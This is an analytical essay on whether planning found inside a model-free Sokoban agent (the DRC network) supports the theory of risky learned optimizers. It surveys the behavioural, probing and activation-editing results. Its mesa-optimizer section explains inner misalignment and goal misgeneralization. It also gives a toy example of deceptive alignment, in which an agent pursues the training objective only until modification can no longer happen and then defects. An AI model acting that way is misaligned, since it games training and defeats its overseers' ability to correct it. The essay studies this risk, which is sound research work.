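# Is planning inside model-free agents evidence of mesa-optimization risk?

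## The agents, the game and the worry about learned optimizers

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent acts in an environment and collects a numerical reward, while a training algorithm adjusts the program so that it collects more. Engineers who want an agent to look ahead have usually given it a simulator of the environment, or a network that learns to act as one, and a search procedure that tries out moves before the agent makes any. Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, trained a fairly ordinary neural network without any of these components, by reward alone, on puzzle games, and it behaved in several respects like a planner. Later researchers examined the internal activations of networks of the same design and reported finding plans there.

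AI safety researchers took an interest in the puzzle-playing networks because training might produce a system that runs its own search, guided by its own objective. Training selects systems that do well on one objective, and such a search is one way to do well. Researchers call a system that does this a mesa-optimizer, and its objective may differ from the one used in training. Some researchers call the puzzle-playing networks the first concrete mesa-optimizers. Others describe them as bounded planners that follow fixed local rules, or attribute the result to an unusually narrow game.

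### Model-based and model-free learning

In reinforcement learning, a model is anything that predicts the next situation and reward from the current situation and a candidate action. Model-based methods first acquire a model and then plan with it. Model-free methods work without a model and estimate from experience which action to take (the policy) or how much reward to expect from here on (the value function).

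MuZero, a DeepMind system, is a clear case of the model-based approach. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, built it from three learned functions. A representation function turns the observations so far into an internal state. A dynamics function takes an internal state and a hypothetical action, and returns a predicted reward and a new internal state. A prediction function outputs a policy and a value for any internal state. Before every move, a separate algorithm, Monte Carlo tree search, uses these functions to grow a tree of possible continuations, with 800 simulations per move in board games and 50 in Atari video games. MuZero then samples its move in proportion to how often the search visited it. The internal states need not resemble real board positions, but a reader of the code can still identify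 the model and the planner.

When the MuZero paper appeared, model-free agents led on Atari games but lagged far behind in chess and Go, so it was natural to conclude that precise lookahead needs a dedicated planning mechanism. One experiment in the same paper slightly weakens that conclusion. The trained system still played Atari well when search was cut to a single simulation, which left the policy network alone to choose the moves. Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest that the policy had absorbed the benefits of search. However, that policy had been trained to imitate the output of a search, while the agent of Guez and colleagues had no search to imitate.

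### Sokoban

In Sokoban, a player pushes boxes onto target squares. The player moves up, down, left or right, and moving into a box pushes it one square if the square beyond it is free. The player can't pull boxes, so a box in a corner is stuck there. Unless that corner is a target, the player can no longer solve the level, though the game continues. The levels in this research are 10×10 grids with four boxes and four targets. The outer squares are walls, which leaves an 8×8 area for play. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) point out in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* that Sokoban is PSPACE-complete, meaning that its general form is as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a moderate (polynomial) amount of memory.

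The reward scheme comes from *Imagination-Augmented Agents for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017). An agent earns 10 for finishing a level, which ends it, and 1 for pushing a box onto a target. It loses 1 for pushing a box off a target, so that it can't build up reward by moving a box on and off repeatedly. It also loses 0.1 at each time step, to encourage faster solutions. Random play would almost never solve a level, so without the smaller rewards an untrained agent would have almost nothing to learn from. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) uses the same figures in its replication. The median level in its training set takes 30 moves. If each of the four boxes goes onto a target once and stays there, the total reward for such a level is 4 + 10 − 3 = 11. Guez and colleagues say that they follow the 2017 scheme but print a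 step penalty of 0.01, a tenth of the original, which may be a misprint.

Guez and colleagues generated 900,000 training levels of ordinary difficulty, then made harder sets by filtering. The medium levels are those that a small version of the agent, with its memory wiped at every step, failed to solve in ten attempts. The hard levels are those that a larger, better-trained version failed to solve in ten attempts.

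### The DRC network

The agent's network is a Deep Repeated ConvLSTM, or DRC. Most later work concerns the version called DRC(3,3), which has three recurrent layers and runs them three times per move. A single move goes like this:

1. An encoder, made of two convolutional layers, turns the picture of the board into a grid with 32 numbers, or channels, for every square.
2. The grid goes into a stack of three ConvLSTM layers. An LSTM is a recurrent unit with a memory and with gates that control how much of the memory it keeps, overwrites and passes on. In a ConvLSTM the memory has the same layout as the board, so every square has its own 32 channels in each layer, and each update combines a square with its immediate neighbours.
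3. The stack runs three times on the same observation, and each run is a tick. All ticks use the same weights. The top layer's output feeds back into the bottom layer at the next tick, so one move gets nine layers of computation in sequence. The memory then carries over to the next move.
4. An output head, a small fully connected network with 256 hidden units, turns the result into a probability for each action and an estimate of the value.

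Each layer mixes only neighbouring squares, so information from the far side of the board would take many updates to arrive. A shortcut called pool-and-inject computes the average and maximum of each channel over the whole board and feeds a combination of them to every square at the next tick. Guez and colleagues found that without this shortcut the network learns more slowly at first but ends up equally good.

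Training uses a standard actor-critic method. After the agent takes an action *a* and then collects a return *g*, the update moves the policy's weights in the direction (*g* − *v*) ∇ log π(*a*), where *v* is the critic's estimate of the return and π(*a*) is the probability the policy gave *a*. This makes an action more likely if it turned out better than expected and less likely if it turned out worse. No term in the training signal directly rewards the network for predicting the next board, comparing moves or holding a plan.

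The replication by Taufeeque and colleagues has 1.29 million parameters, compared with about 2.04 million in the original. The replication's weights are public, and *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) analyses the same network. Bush and colleagues trained their own DRC(3,3) for 250 million steps, using a symbolic encoding of the board instead of an image.

### What the behaviour showed

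Guez and colleagues treat an agent as planning to the extent that it generalizes over a vast space of situations, learns from limited data and makes good use of extra time. They chose this behavioral definition over one based on mechanism.

On the ordinary Sokoban levels, DRC(3,3) beat every other type of network tested. After 20 million training steps it solved 80% of unseen levels, compared with 25% for a plain convolutional network and 21% for I2A, an agent with a built-in learned simulator. After a billion steps it solved 99%, but a ResNet, a deep feedforward network with no memory and about 25 times as many parameters, had reached 96%, so a high score on these levels is weak evidence of anything like deliberation. On the medium levels, a DRC with nine layers and one tick learned more slowly than DRC(3,3) but ended up ahead, at 94% against 91.5%. On the hard levels, explicit search still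 did better when given more time. A tree search guided by a small DRC solved 94% in ten hours, while the nine-layer DRC alone solved 80% in less than 48 minutes.

The researchers tested data efficiency by limiting the number of training levels. When trained on only 10,000 levels, DRC(3,3) did 6.5 percentage points worse on unseen levels than on its training levels, while DRC(1,1), which has one layer and one tick, did 33.5 points worse. Networks trained on only 1,000 levels did worse even on those levels, which the researchers attributed to exploration, since a small set lacks the easy levels that would prepare an agent for difficult ones. They also tested the networks on levels with seven boxes, after training only on levels with four. The performance of DRC(3,3) dropped by 3.5% and stayed above 90%, while that of DRC(1,1) dropped by 18.5%. I2A had dropped by 34% in the same kind of test.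 These results are consistent with a network that plans, but also with one that has learned very good general habits for pushing boxes.

The test with thinking steps is more relevant to the question. At the start of a level, the researchers replaced the agent's moves with null actions for up to ten time steps, which kept the board still while the network computed for at most thirty more ticks. The DRC's success rate rose by about 5% on medium levels, which are harder than those it trained on. This result covers five networks, each tested on the same 5,000 levels. A simpler LSTM without the board-shaped memory showed no such gain. Taufeeque and colleagues credit Guez and colleagues with a more exact figure of 4.7% for six thinking steps, but the original text contains only the rounded figure and "up to 10" steps. In the replication, success drops slightly beyond sixteen thinking steps.

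The weights and the observation stay the same during those steps, so the gain must come from what the extra ticks do to the memory. That is a more specific finding than a high score, but the effect is modest and processes other than planning could produce it. For example, a network would also benefit from waiting if its memory needed some ticks to settle after a blank start. Bush and colleagues raise the general doubt that such behaviour may come from other mechanisms that happen to resemble planning in the environments studied. To address this, they ran experiments on the activations.

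### Mesa-optimizers

The theoretical worry dates from the same year as the DRC. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) calls a system an "optimizer" only if it internally searches through possible outputs, plans or policies for those that score high on an objective it explicitly represents. The definition therefore depends on the system's algorithm, not its results. A bottle cap reliably keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimizer because its designer did the searching.

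Gradient descent, the usual training algorithm, is an optimizer in this sense because it searches through possible weights. Hubinger and colleagues call it the base optimizer, and they call the criterion it uses to select weights the base objective, which in Sokoban is expected reward. If the trained network is itself an optimizer, it is a mesa-optimizer, and the criterion it uses to choose among its own candidate outputs is the mesa-objective. The term "mesa-optimizer" refers to the whole network running a certain kind of algorithm and doesn't imply a second agent hidden inside.

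Programmers do not specify the mesa-objective. Training selects only for good outputs in training situations, so any mesa-objective that produces them can survive. The inner alignment problem is to make the mesa-objective match the base objective, and a mismatch is called inner misalignment. Outer alignment concerns whether the base objective captures what the programmers want. Suppose that a maze agent earns reward for reaching doors, and that every door in training is red. "Reach a door" and "reach something red" then earn the same reward. In new mazes with blue doors and red objects that are not doors, an agent with the second objective would still navigate well, but it would go past the doors to the red objects. Hubinger and colleagues call such a mesa-optimizer pseudo-aligned because its objective agrees with the base objective on past data but not beyond it.

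Deceptive alignment is an extreme version in which a mesa-optimizer with a different objective pursues the base objective during training to keep its own from being changed. Hubinger and colleagues give three conditions for this. The mesa-objective must extend across parameter updates, the system must have some model of the base objective and of the fact that training selects for it, and the system must expect the threat of modification to end. In their toy example, the base objective is to reach corner A of a small grid and the mesa-objective is to reach corner B. The agent has five episodes, and training can modify it only after each of the first two. An agent that goes to A twice and then to B reaches B three times, while one that heads for B at once reaches it only once before training replaces its objective.

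Training could in principle fill a network with ready-made responses instead of a search. Hubinger and colleagues use a small calculation to argue that variety tips the balance. Let an environment contain *N* kinds of situation, each of which needs its own policy. The base optimizer has *P* bits of optimization to spend, and a network that can itself do *x* bits of optimization at run time costs *f*(*x*) of them. The remainder has to stretch over all *N* situations, whereas run-time search goes entirely to the situation at hand, so each situation receives

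(*P* − *f*(*x*)) / *N* + *x*.

If *f* grows ever more steeply, the best *x* is where the slope of *f* equals *N*, and a more varied environment justifies more internal search. They add that a search procedure is more compact than a long list of responses, and that memory between steps makes search easier to implement. Pressure to compute quickly should instead favour heuristics.

Procedurally generated Sokoban levels and a small recurrent network come close to this recipe. Guez and colleagues chose such domains because memorizing fails in them, so finding a planner there is weaker evidence of how often training would produce one elsewhere. Even so, Hubinger and colleagues had expected that producing a mesa-optimizer with the systems of that time would probably require an artificial setup designed for the purpose, whereas the DRC was built from standard components and trained with a standard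 method. Hubinger and colleagues called their own work speculative. They wrote that no general and precise definition of an optimizer existed, and that it was unclear whether search is either necessary or sufficient for the coherent objectives that worried them.

Their definition of a mesa-optimizer depends on the algorithm inside the network, so no score or gain from thinking steps can make the DRC one. Even if the DRC did qualify, that wouldn't make it dangerous, since it might optimize for exactly the objective its designers intended. How much, then, should the discovery of a network that learned to plan raise anyone's estimate of the chance that training will produce dangerous learned optimizers?

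## Splitting the risk claim into parts that can be tested

Anyone who argues from a network that plans in Sokoban to a risk of dangerous learned optimizers relies on five claims:

1. The agent has a plan, and the plan drives its actions.
2. The agent finds the plan by search: it generates several candidate plans, evaluates them and selects the best.
3. The search evaluates candidates by an objective of the agent's own, which the network represents internally.
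4. That objective can come apart from the base objective in new conditions while the agent remains competent.
5. The same would happen in systems that are broader and more capable than a Sokoban player.

Each claim could be false even if all the earlier ones were true, so evidence for one only partly supports the whole. Suppose someone gives each claim an 80% chance of being true if the earlier ones are. The chance that all five are true is then 0.8⁵, or about 33%. If an experiment proves that the agent has a plan and acts on it, the chance rises only to 0.8⁴, or about 41%, because the experiment didn't test the other four claims.

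### Where each step can fail

Taufeeque and colleagues define a plan as a sequence of future actions and define search separately, so a network could arrive at a plan without comparing alternatives. The forum post *A recurrent CNN finds maze paths by filling dead ends* describes a likely case, from a February 2023 experiment at FAR.AI, the research organisation behind much of the Sokoban work. The experimenter trained a recurrent convolutional network on 9×9 mazes, using the correct path as the label, then ran it on a 33×33 maze and plotted its output over 40 iterations. The network seems to mark dead ends as negative and the start and goal as positive, then spread these marks along the corridors. A junction turns negative once all but one of its branches have filled with negative marks, and positive if a positive mark has reached it, until only the route remains. These mazes have exactly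 one route between any two points, so the network never has to choose between routes. The experimenter inferred this algorithm from the plots and did not report testing it by editing the network, but dead-end filling is a known way to solve mazes and involves no comparison of plans.

Even a network that compares plans may lack an objective of its own. It could develop two partial routes at once and keep whichever connects first, without any part of the network scoring how good an outcome is. Behaviour shows what an agent achieves, such as pushing boxes onto targets, but not whether the agent represents that goal anywhere. Hubinger and colleagues use the term "behavioral objective" for whatever goal an observer could infer from a system's actions, and they point out that arguably everything has one, even a bottle cap.

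If the agent does represent an objective, that objective may be the intended one. Training may not settle whether it is, as with the maze agent that saw only red doors, and researchers then have to change the environment to find out. The result would be evidence of risk only if the agent stayed competent. An agent that wanders aimlessly has only failed to generalize, but one that navigates well to red objects and ignores the blue doors shows goal misgeneralization, which means it competently pursues a goal that matched the intended one only in training.

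Some danger could remain even if an early step fails. Hubinger and colleagues leave open whether coherent objectives require search, so a network of well-tuned habits might also pursue the wrong goal competently. Evidence against search in the DRC would weaken the argument from mesa-optimization but wouldn't show that such networks are safe.

The last claim is that the optimizer's objective and procedure generalize to the real world. Hubinger and colleagues are particularly concerned about optimizers of this kind. A procedure for routing boxes around a grid could satisfy the first four claims and still be useless elsewhere.

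### Three readings of the same network

Some researchers read the DRC as an early mesa-optimizer. The 2024 forum post *Pacing outside the box: RNNs learn to plan in Sokoban*, which announced the public replication of the network, called it one when the evidence was still behavioural. A reply in the comments, apparently by one of the researchers, more cautiously called the network a very good candidate, with "exactly how good" still to be seen. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* makes the strongest claim. It says that mesa-optimizers that act in an environment do exist, and it identifies a planning process and a learned value function in the DRC. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, in *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, slides on the same work, also call the network a concrete example of a mesa-optimizer, but claim to have found only "sort of a value function".

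This reading may not fit the definition of a mesa-optimizer. Hubinger and colleagues require search, but Taufeeque and colleagues report, with low confidence, that the DRC does not generate several plans and select the one with the highest predicted value. The network is a mesa-optimizer only if that finding is wrong or "search" includes less explicit procedures.

Others see a bounded heuristic planner, which builds and revises plans by fixed local rules. One rule might be to extend a route by one square unless a wall is in the way. On this view the plan is real and drives behaviour, but the network has no general objective that it could apply elsewhere. The maze post says something similar about its own, simpler network. It calls the network "technically a learned optimizer" because it can connect any two points, but says its range of goals is too limited for studying more capable mesa-optimizers.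 A commenter on *Pacing outside the box* proposed that extra thinking time only lets the network extract more complex features from the current board, as a deeper network would. This explanation disputes that there is a plan at all, so experiments on the network's activations can test it directly. Another commenter accepted that the agent seemed to plan but doubted that it would behave as a utility maximizer, a system that consistently picks whatever scores highest on one measure.

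Even if the planning is real, it could also be an artifact of a narrow environment, meaning that it arose because an unusual game was paired with an unusually suitable network. A Sokoban solution is a set of routes on a grid, and the DRC's memory has the same layout as the board, so it has a natural place to store such routes. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* covers one architecture and one game, which it lists as a limitation, and notes that a transformer or a different game might lead to a quite different algorithm.

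The table gives the results to expect if each reading, in its pure form, is right.

| Test | Early mesa-optimizer | Bounded heuristic planner | Artifact of a narrow environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar levels | The agent copes with new sizes and layouts if it has enough time to compute. | The agent does well where its rules happen to work, and fails on some easy levels that break them. | Skill fades as levels depart from the kind used in training. |
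| Changed goals | Given a new objective inside the same network, the agent plans for it competently. | The agent can switch to another box or target, but it can't plan for a new kind of goal. | Training produces no planner where goals don't correspond to routes on a board. |
| Other architectures | Many kinds of network learn to search when the task rewards it. | Different networks learn different rules, and only some of them form plans. | Planning appears only where the network's layout suits the game. |
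| Edits to the network | An edit to the stored objective changes which plan wins, and the rest of the plan adjusts to it. | An edit to a rule changes plans piece by piece, and no single edit changes the goal. | Edits work here, but the same methods find nothing similar in networks trained on other tasks. |

Some obvious experiments can't distinguish a mesa-optimizer from a heuristic planner. If researchers edit the activations that encode a planned push and the agent then pushes the box the new way, they have confirmed that the plan drives behaviour, but either kind of agent would pass this test. Success on larger boards is also weak evidence of search, because a rule that extends a route by one square works on a board of any size, as does dead-end filling. A better experiment would change what counts as a good outcome and check whether the agent's whole plan changes to pursue it.

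The readings can also all be partly true. The mesa-optimizer and heuristic-planner readings disagree about search and objectives in this network, while the artifact reading mostly concerns whether the result extends to other networks. For example, the DRC might compare two routes for a single box in a way that resembles search but order the boxes by crude heuristics, and both abilities might come from the grid. Someone who held that view would accept the first claim fully and the second in part, and would doubt the fifth.

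### How far one example moves an estimate

A likelihood ratio measures how strongly a finding supports a hypothesis. It is the probability of the finding if the hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. The ratio multiplies the odds that someone gave the hypothesis beforehand:

odds after = odds before × P(finding | true) / P(finding | false).

A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, however striking the finding is.

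The discovery of a planner inside the Sokoban network is strong evidence that reward-only training can produce a network that plans internally. In a purely illustrative calculation, a reader starts at 50%, or odds of 1 to 1, that such networks are possible. If they are possible, the chance that researchers would have found a convincing case by now might be 60%. If they are impossible, the chance that researchers would have convinced themselves by mistake might be 1%. A convincing case is therefore 60 times as likely if such networks are possible, so finding one moves the reader's odds to 60 to 1, or about 98%.

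The same reader might give a 10% probability, or odds of 1 to 9, to the hypothesis that training capable AI systems often produces learned optimizers with harmful objectives. Researchers chose Sokoban because it rewards planning, so they had a good chance of finding a planner there whether or not harmful optimizers are common elsewhere. If that chance is 90% when harmful optimizers are common and 75% when they are rare, finding a planner multiplies the odds by only 1.2. The odds become 1.2 to 9, a probability of about 12%.

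With the same numbers, a failure to find any planner would have changed the estimate more. Its probability would have been 10% if harmful optimizers are common and 25% if they are rare, a ratio of 0.4, which would have lowered the estimate from 10% to about 4%. When researchers look in the most favourable place, failure is stronger evidence than success. A positive finding from a less favourable place would be much stronger evidence. Suppose researchers found an internal search for a harmful objective in a capable, general system that nobody had selected for planning, and the chance of this was 30% if such optimizers are common and 3% if they are rare. The ratio would be 10, and the estimate would rise from 10% to about 53%.

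Repeating the Sokoban experiment doesn't close this gap. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* reports similar structures in five networks trained from different random starting points. This is good evidence that the training setup reliably produces these structures, but poor evidence about other setups, because all five networks share a design, a game and a reward. Estimating how often training produces mesa-optimizers would require a sample of different systems, including many whose tasks don't obviously call for planning.

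### The conditions that Hubinger and colleagues expected to matter

In 2019, before anyone had published an analysis of plans inside the DRC, Hubinger and colleagues listed the conditions they thought would favour mesa-optimizers, so we can check the Sokoban setting against their list.

Hubinger and colleagues expected varied, branching tasks to favour search, and Sokoban only partly meets this condition. The 900,000 training levels have different layouts, but the calculation behind the argument assumes that each kind of situation needs a completely distinct policy. Sokoban levels share one set of rules, so much of what works on one level works on others. The effective number of distinct situations must be well below 900,000, and Hubinger and colleagues admit that their way of counting situations is vague. They also suggest restricting AI systems to narrow tasks to make mesa-optimizers less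 likely. Planning appeared in Sokoban even though a single puzzle game is a very narrow task by that standard.

The size of the network matters in two opposite ways, which the paper discusses together under "model capacity". The forum version, *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization*, separates them. A wide algorithmic range, meaning a large variety of algorithms the network could implement, makes training more likely to find an optimizer at all. A tight limit on size pushes training towards compact policies such as search. The DRC has both properties. Its recurrent design allows many kinds of computation, while its 1.29 million parameters come to about 1.4 per training level. Even at 32 bits per parameter, that is about 46 bits per level, so the network can't simply store the solutions move by move, which would take 60 bits for a 30-move solution with four options per move.

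A bias towards simple algorithms should have a similar effect, and Hubinger and colleagues name weight-sharing as one source of it. The DRC's convolutional layers apply the same weights at every square and every tick, so the Sokoban case clearly meets this condition. But simplicity favours any compact, general policy, including a few local rules that work on every square, and weight-sharing suits such rules particularly well. The bias therefore explains why the network didn't memorize levels, but it doesn't favour a mesa-optimizer over a bounded heuristic planner.

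Hubinger and colleagues also expected memory between steps to make search more likely, and pressure to compute quickly to make it less likely. The DRC has such a memory, and the reward includes a penalty of 0.1 for each move but none for computation within a move. An agent that wastes ten moves to gain computing time therefore loses 1 point, while finishing a level earns 10. Ignoring the smaller rewards and any discounting of later ones, the delay increases the expected reward if it raises the chance of finishing by more than ten percentage points.

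Training must also be able to reach the optimizer by small steps that each improve performance, or nearly so. Hubinger and colleagues worried that a search algorithm might bring no benefit until a large part of it was in place. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* reports that the DRC's connections that make competing directions suppress one another formed within about the first 19 million of 2 billion training steps, so at least that component was easy to reach. Hubinger and colleagues also thought that built-in search would reduce the benefit of learning a search algorithm, and the DRC's designers gave it no built-in search.

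Sokoban doesn't meet one condition on the list because it has no other agents to model. Hubinger and colleagues thought that tasks involving people would encourage mesa-optimization, since a system that can reason about how people pursue goals might reuse the same machinery to pursue its own. The Sokoban results can't test this idea.

The paper also contains a conditional prediction about a DQN, a standard model-free agent that learns the value of each possible action. Hubinger and colleagues wrote that if a plain DQN could learn to play chess well with reasonable computing resources, it would plausibly have to learn something like a tree search internally, and so become a mesa-optimizer. The same reasoning applies to Sokoban, although the agent studied there, the DRC, is not a DQN. Guez and colleagues had published their behavioural results a few months before the paper appeared, so only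 the later evidence from inside the network counts as a successful prediction. The prediction was also somewhat risky, because researchers conventionally associate this kind of planning with agents that have an explicit world model, as Bush and colleagues note.

That success supports the part of the theory that links varied tasks, compact networks and run-time memory to internal planning. It supports the prediction of a tree search less well, because whether the DRC searches is still in dispute. If it does search, it came earlier than Hubinger and colleagues expected. They expect wrong objectives for separate reasons. Training can't distinguish objectives that produce the same outputs, and a simple stand-in for the base objective can reduce the computation the network needs at run time. A DRC that planned for exactly the reward it was trained on would have confirmed the prediction about planning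 just as well.

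## Checking that the agent forms a plan and acts on it

Bush and colleagues tested the first claim, that the agent has a plan that drives its actions, on a DRC(3,3) they trained. In their definition, an agent plans if it forms sequences of possible future actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and lets them influence its actions. This definition omits the usual condition that the agent have an explicit model of its environment.

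They first tried to read planned moves from the network's activations, then watched how these readings changed as the network computed, and finally edited the activations to see whether the agent's behaviour changed to match. Requiring the agent to evaluate its plans goes beyond the first claim and matters mainly for the dispute about search.

### Reading planned moves from the activations

What happens on a Sokoban square depends only on the squares next to it, so Bush and colleagues guessed that the network would store its plan square by square. They defined two concepts, each of which gives every square one of five labels (up, down, left, right or never):

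- **Agent approach direction** is the direction from which the agent will next step onto the square. The label is "never" if the agent won't step there again in the episode.
- **Box push direction** is the direction in which the agent will next push a box off the square. The label is "never" if the agent won't push a box off it again.

Suppose the agent will push a box two squares right and then one square up. The box's starting square and the next square get the box push direction label "right", and the square where the box turns gets "up". The labels record what the agent goes on to do, including its mistakes, so the researchers could assign them only after an episode ended.

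To read the concepts they used probes, which are simple models trained to extract one piece of information from a network's activations. Their basic probe takes the 32 numbers that one layer's memory holds for one square, and computes a score for each label *k*:

*l*ₖ = *w*ₖ · *g*

Here *g* is the list of 32 activations and *w*ₖ is a list of 32 weights learned for that label. The probe predicts the label with the highest score. With five labels, the probe has 160 weights, far too few for it to solve Sokoban levels by itself. Bush and colleagues trained probes on 3,000 episodes and tested them on 1,000 episodes from a separate set of levels.

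Most squares have the label "never", so a probe could reach high accuracy by always giving that answer. Bush and colleagues therefore used the macro F1 score. For each label, F1 combines the share of the probe's predictions of that label that are right with the share of the label's true cases that the probe finds. Macro F1 is the unweighted average over the five labels, so a probe that always answers "never" scores at most 0.2.

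A good score could be misleading because part of the answer is visible on the board. A wall square, for example, always has the label "never", and a probe could learn that without the network. Bush and colleagues therefore trained the same kind of probe on the raw observation, using the same labels. The gap between the probes' scores measures what the network's computation has added. According to *Interpreting planning in model-free RL*, Thomas Bush's online summary of the work, probes on the network scored above 0.8 for agent approach direction and above 0.86 for box push direction at every layer. The probes on the observation scored about 0.2 and 0.25.

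Bush and colleagues also tried probes that take a 3×3 patch of squares as input. Averaged over the five labels, the observation probes improve to about 0.46 and 0.52, while the network probes improve much less, to about 0.89 and 0.94. The network evidently stores most of the information about a square at that square. The observation probes are still at some disadvantage, because their input covers only a small patch while the network's memory already contains information from the whole board. The gap therefore shows that the network has computed something about future routes, but not how it did so.

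The method can also give a negative result. Bush and colleagues tested whether the network stores its plan as a list of upcoming actions, such as "left, left, up". They trained much larger probes, with 10,240 weights and access to a layer's whole memory, to predict the agent's action between one and ten steps ahead. These probes did only slightly better than probes trained on the observation, so the network apparently doesn't store its plan this way, at least not in a form that a linear probe can read.

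A probe can also read information that the network doesn't use. The DRC has to estimate future reward, which depends on how many moves remain, so it might work out the boxes' routes for that estimate but select its moves through separate reflexes. Taufeeque and colleagues therefore set two conditions for saying that a network causally represents a plan. A simple model must be able to read the plan from the activations, and editing the activations to change the plan must change the agent's actions to match.

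### Watching the plan form

When Bush and colleagues applied their probes to every square of a board, the labels tended to form continuous routes from particular boxes to particular targets. The routes often covered the whole level early in an episode. They contained mistakes, more often in the agent's own path than in the boxes' routes, but the agent's later plans nearly always corrected them.

A network could produce such a map without planning if it had learned to recall a suitable route for each familiar arrangement of walls and boxes. Bush points out in the summary that extra time need not make a recalled route more accurate, but should help a process that builds a plan step by step. The researchers therefore gave the agent five thinking steps at the start of 1,000 episodes, which allowed 15 extra ticks, and read the plan after every tick. They scored each reading against what the agent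 later did. The scores rose over the 15 ticks at all three layers.

Some of that rise could come from a memory that starts blank and needs a few ticks to settle. A second experiment makes this less likely to be the full explanation. Bush and colleagues built levels with a corridor that has a box and a target at its far end, and a second target in its entrance with another box beside it. Pushing the nearer box onto the nearer target earns an immediate reward but blocks the corridor, which makes the level unsolvable. When the corridor was two squares long, the shortest length, the agent solved at least half of the levels without any thinking steps. When it was 14 squares long, the agent needed three thinking steps to do the same. If the memory only had to settle, corridor length shouldn't matter.

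In the examples with long corridors, the agent's planned path grew backwards from the far end. When the path reached the entrance, the plan changed and the agent moved the nearer box out of the way. The agent therefore used the extra time to extend a route, but this doesn't show what kind of process extends it. A fixed local rule would also need more ticks to cover a longer distance in a network whose layers mostly connect neighbouring squares.

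Bush and colleagues also changed levels while the agent was playing. In the examples they show, the agent formed a new route when a wall appeared across the old one. When removing a wall opened a shorter route, the agent switched to it in three of the five examples and kept its old plan in the other two. They also gave the network boards without the agent on them. It still formed routes from boxes to targets, though in some of these levels the plan later faded. These examples were handpicked, so they don't show how often each behavior occurs.

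To find out when this ability develops, the researchers saved a copy of the network every million steps for the first 50 million steps of training, and trained new probes on each copy. They measured how well the probes could read the plan, how much the plan improved between the first and the fifteenth extra tick, and how many of 1,000 medium levels the agent could solve only with thinking steps. All three measures rose together. This is weak evidence that plan improvement is why thinking steps help, because most abilities improve early in training. However, it would have counted against that explanation if the agent had benefited from thinking steps long before its plans could improve.

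### Making the agent follow a different plan

The third step was to change the plan and see what the agent did. If *w*ₖ is the list of weights that a probe uses to detect label *k*, adding it to the activations *g* at a square raises the score for that label:

*g*′ = *g* + *w*ₖ

Bush and colleagues did this in levels that offer a short route and a long one. In one type, the agent has to walk to the part of the board that holds all the boxes and targets. In the other, three boxes are already next to targets and the agent has to push the fourth along one of two routes. Without intervention, the agent takes the short route. At every step, the researchers added the "never" label to the squares of the short route. Until the agent had set off along the long route, they also added that route's direction at its start.

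An edit counted as successful only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. The researchers designed 25 levels of each type and made eight versions of each by rotation and reflection, giving 200 levels per type. As a control, they made the same edits with vectors of similar size from randomly initialized probes. The table gives the average success rates over five trained and five random probes.

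| Layer edited | Agent's route, trained probes | Agent's route, random probes | Box's route, trained probes | Box's route, random probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The trained probes did better in every comparison, but the random ones did surprisingly well. The random probes' results also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 37.9 percentage points across the five probes for the agent's route at layer 3. Their average success rate there was 27.8%, and since a success rate can't be negative, at least one of them must have sent the agent the long way in more than half of the levels. When a level has only two routes, almost any disturbance that steers the agent away from one may send it down the other. The evidence is clearest for the box's route at layer 3, where random edits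 almost never worked, and much less convincing for the box's route at layer 1.

Further tests suggest that the agent chooses its own path and the boxes' routes somewhat differently. When Bush and colleagues left out the "never" labels and added only the direction of the long route, success fell in both types of level, but much more in those testing the agent's route. They suggest that the agent chooses its own path largely by avoiding squares marked "never", and relies on this less when choosing routes for boxes.

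An edit can also change behaviour by breaking the network. Bush and colleagues found that success fell when they scaled their edits up too far, probably because the activations no longer resembled any that the network normally produces. Requiring the agent to finish the level excludes the worst damage, but a further experiment does more to rule out this explanation. The researchers made another 200 levels, again from 25 designs, in which a tempting first push seals off a corridor. The agent solved none of them by default and most of them with thinking steps. When the researchers instead wrote the right piece of plan into its memory, such as a step into the corridor, it solved many levels that it would otherwise have failed, an improvement that damage to the network could hardly produce.

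The remaining weakness is in the levels, which are handmade. Researchers naturally design levels where the effect they are looking for would be easy to see, and this can make a method look more effective than it is. These levels offer one clear choice between two routes, and the 200 levels of each type contain only 25 independent designs.

### Repeating the test on hard levels

Taufeeque and colleagues made the same criticism, arguing that most of the handmade levels don't require long-term planning. The May 2025 revision of their paper reports tests of a separately trained DRC(3,3) on the hard Sokoban levels, which a greedy player can't solve. Their probes read all three layers at once, or 192 numbers per square. The probe for box direction reached an F1 of 86.4%, and the one for agent direction 72.3%. The box probe correctly predicted over 90% of the box moves that the agent eventually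 made, up to 50 steps in advance. The median training level takes only 30 moves.

They report that observing causal effects on these levels required a more precise edit than simply adding the probe's weights. Let *h* be the activations at a square and *p* the probe's weights for the desired direction. The edit makes the smallest change that raises the probe's score for that direction to at least a chosen level α:

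*h*′ = *h* + (*p* / ‖*p*‖²) · max(0, α − *h* · *p*)

It also sets the scores for the other labels to zero. A value of α that is too low has no effect, and one that is too high makes the agent act at random. Taufeeque and colleagues tried a range of values for α and used the one with the largest effect.

On average, 49.3% of the edits to box direction changed the agent's action as intended, compared with 7.1% of the edits to agent direction. Many of the box edits failed because the agent tended to refuse pushes that would leave a box stuck against a wall when the rest of its plan required moving the box away from the wall. Taufeeque and colleagues therefore added a best-case measure. For each situation, they tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if at least one worked without producing an obvious deadlock. On this measure, the success rates were 82.5% for boxes and 20.7%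 for the agent.

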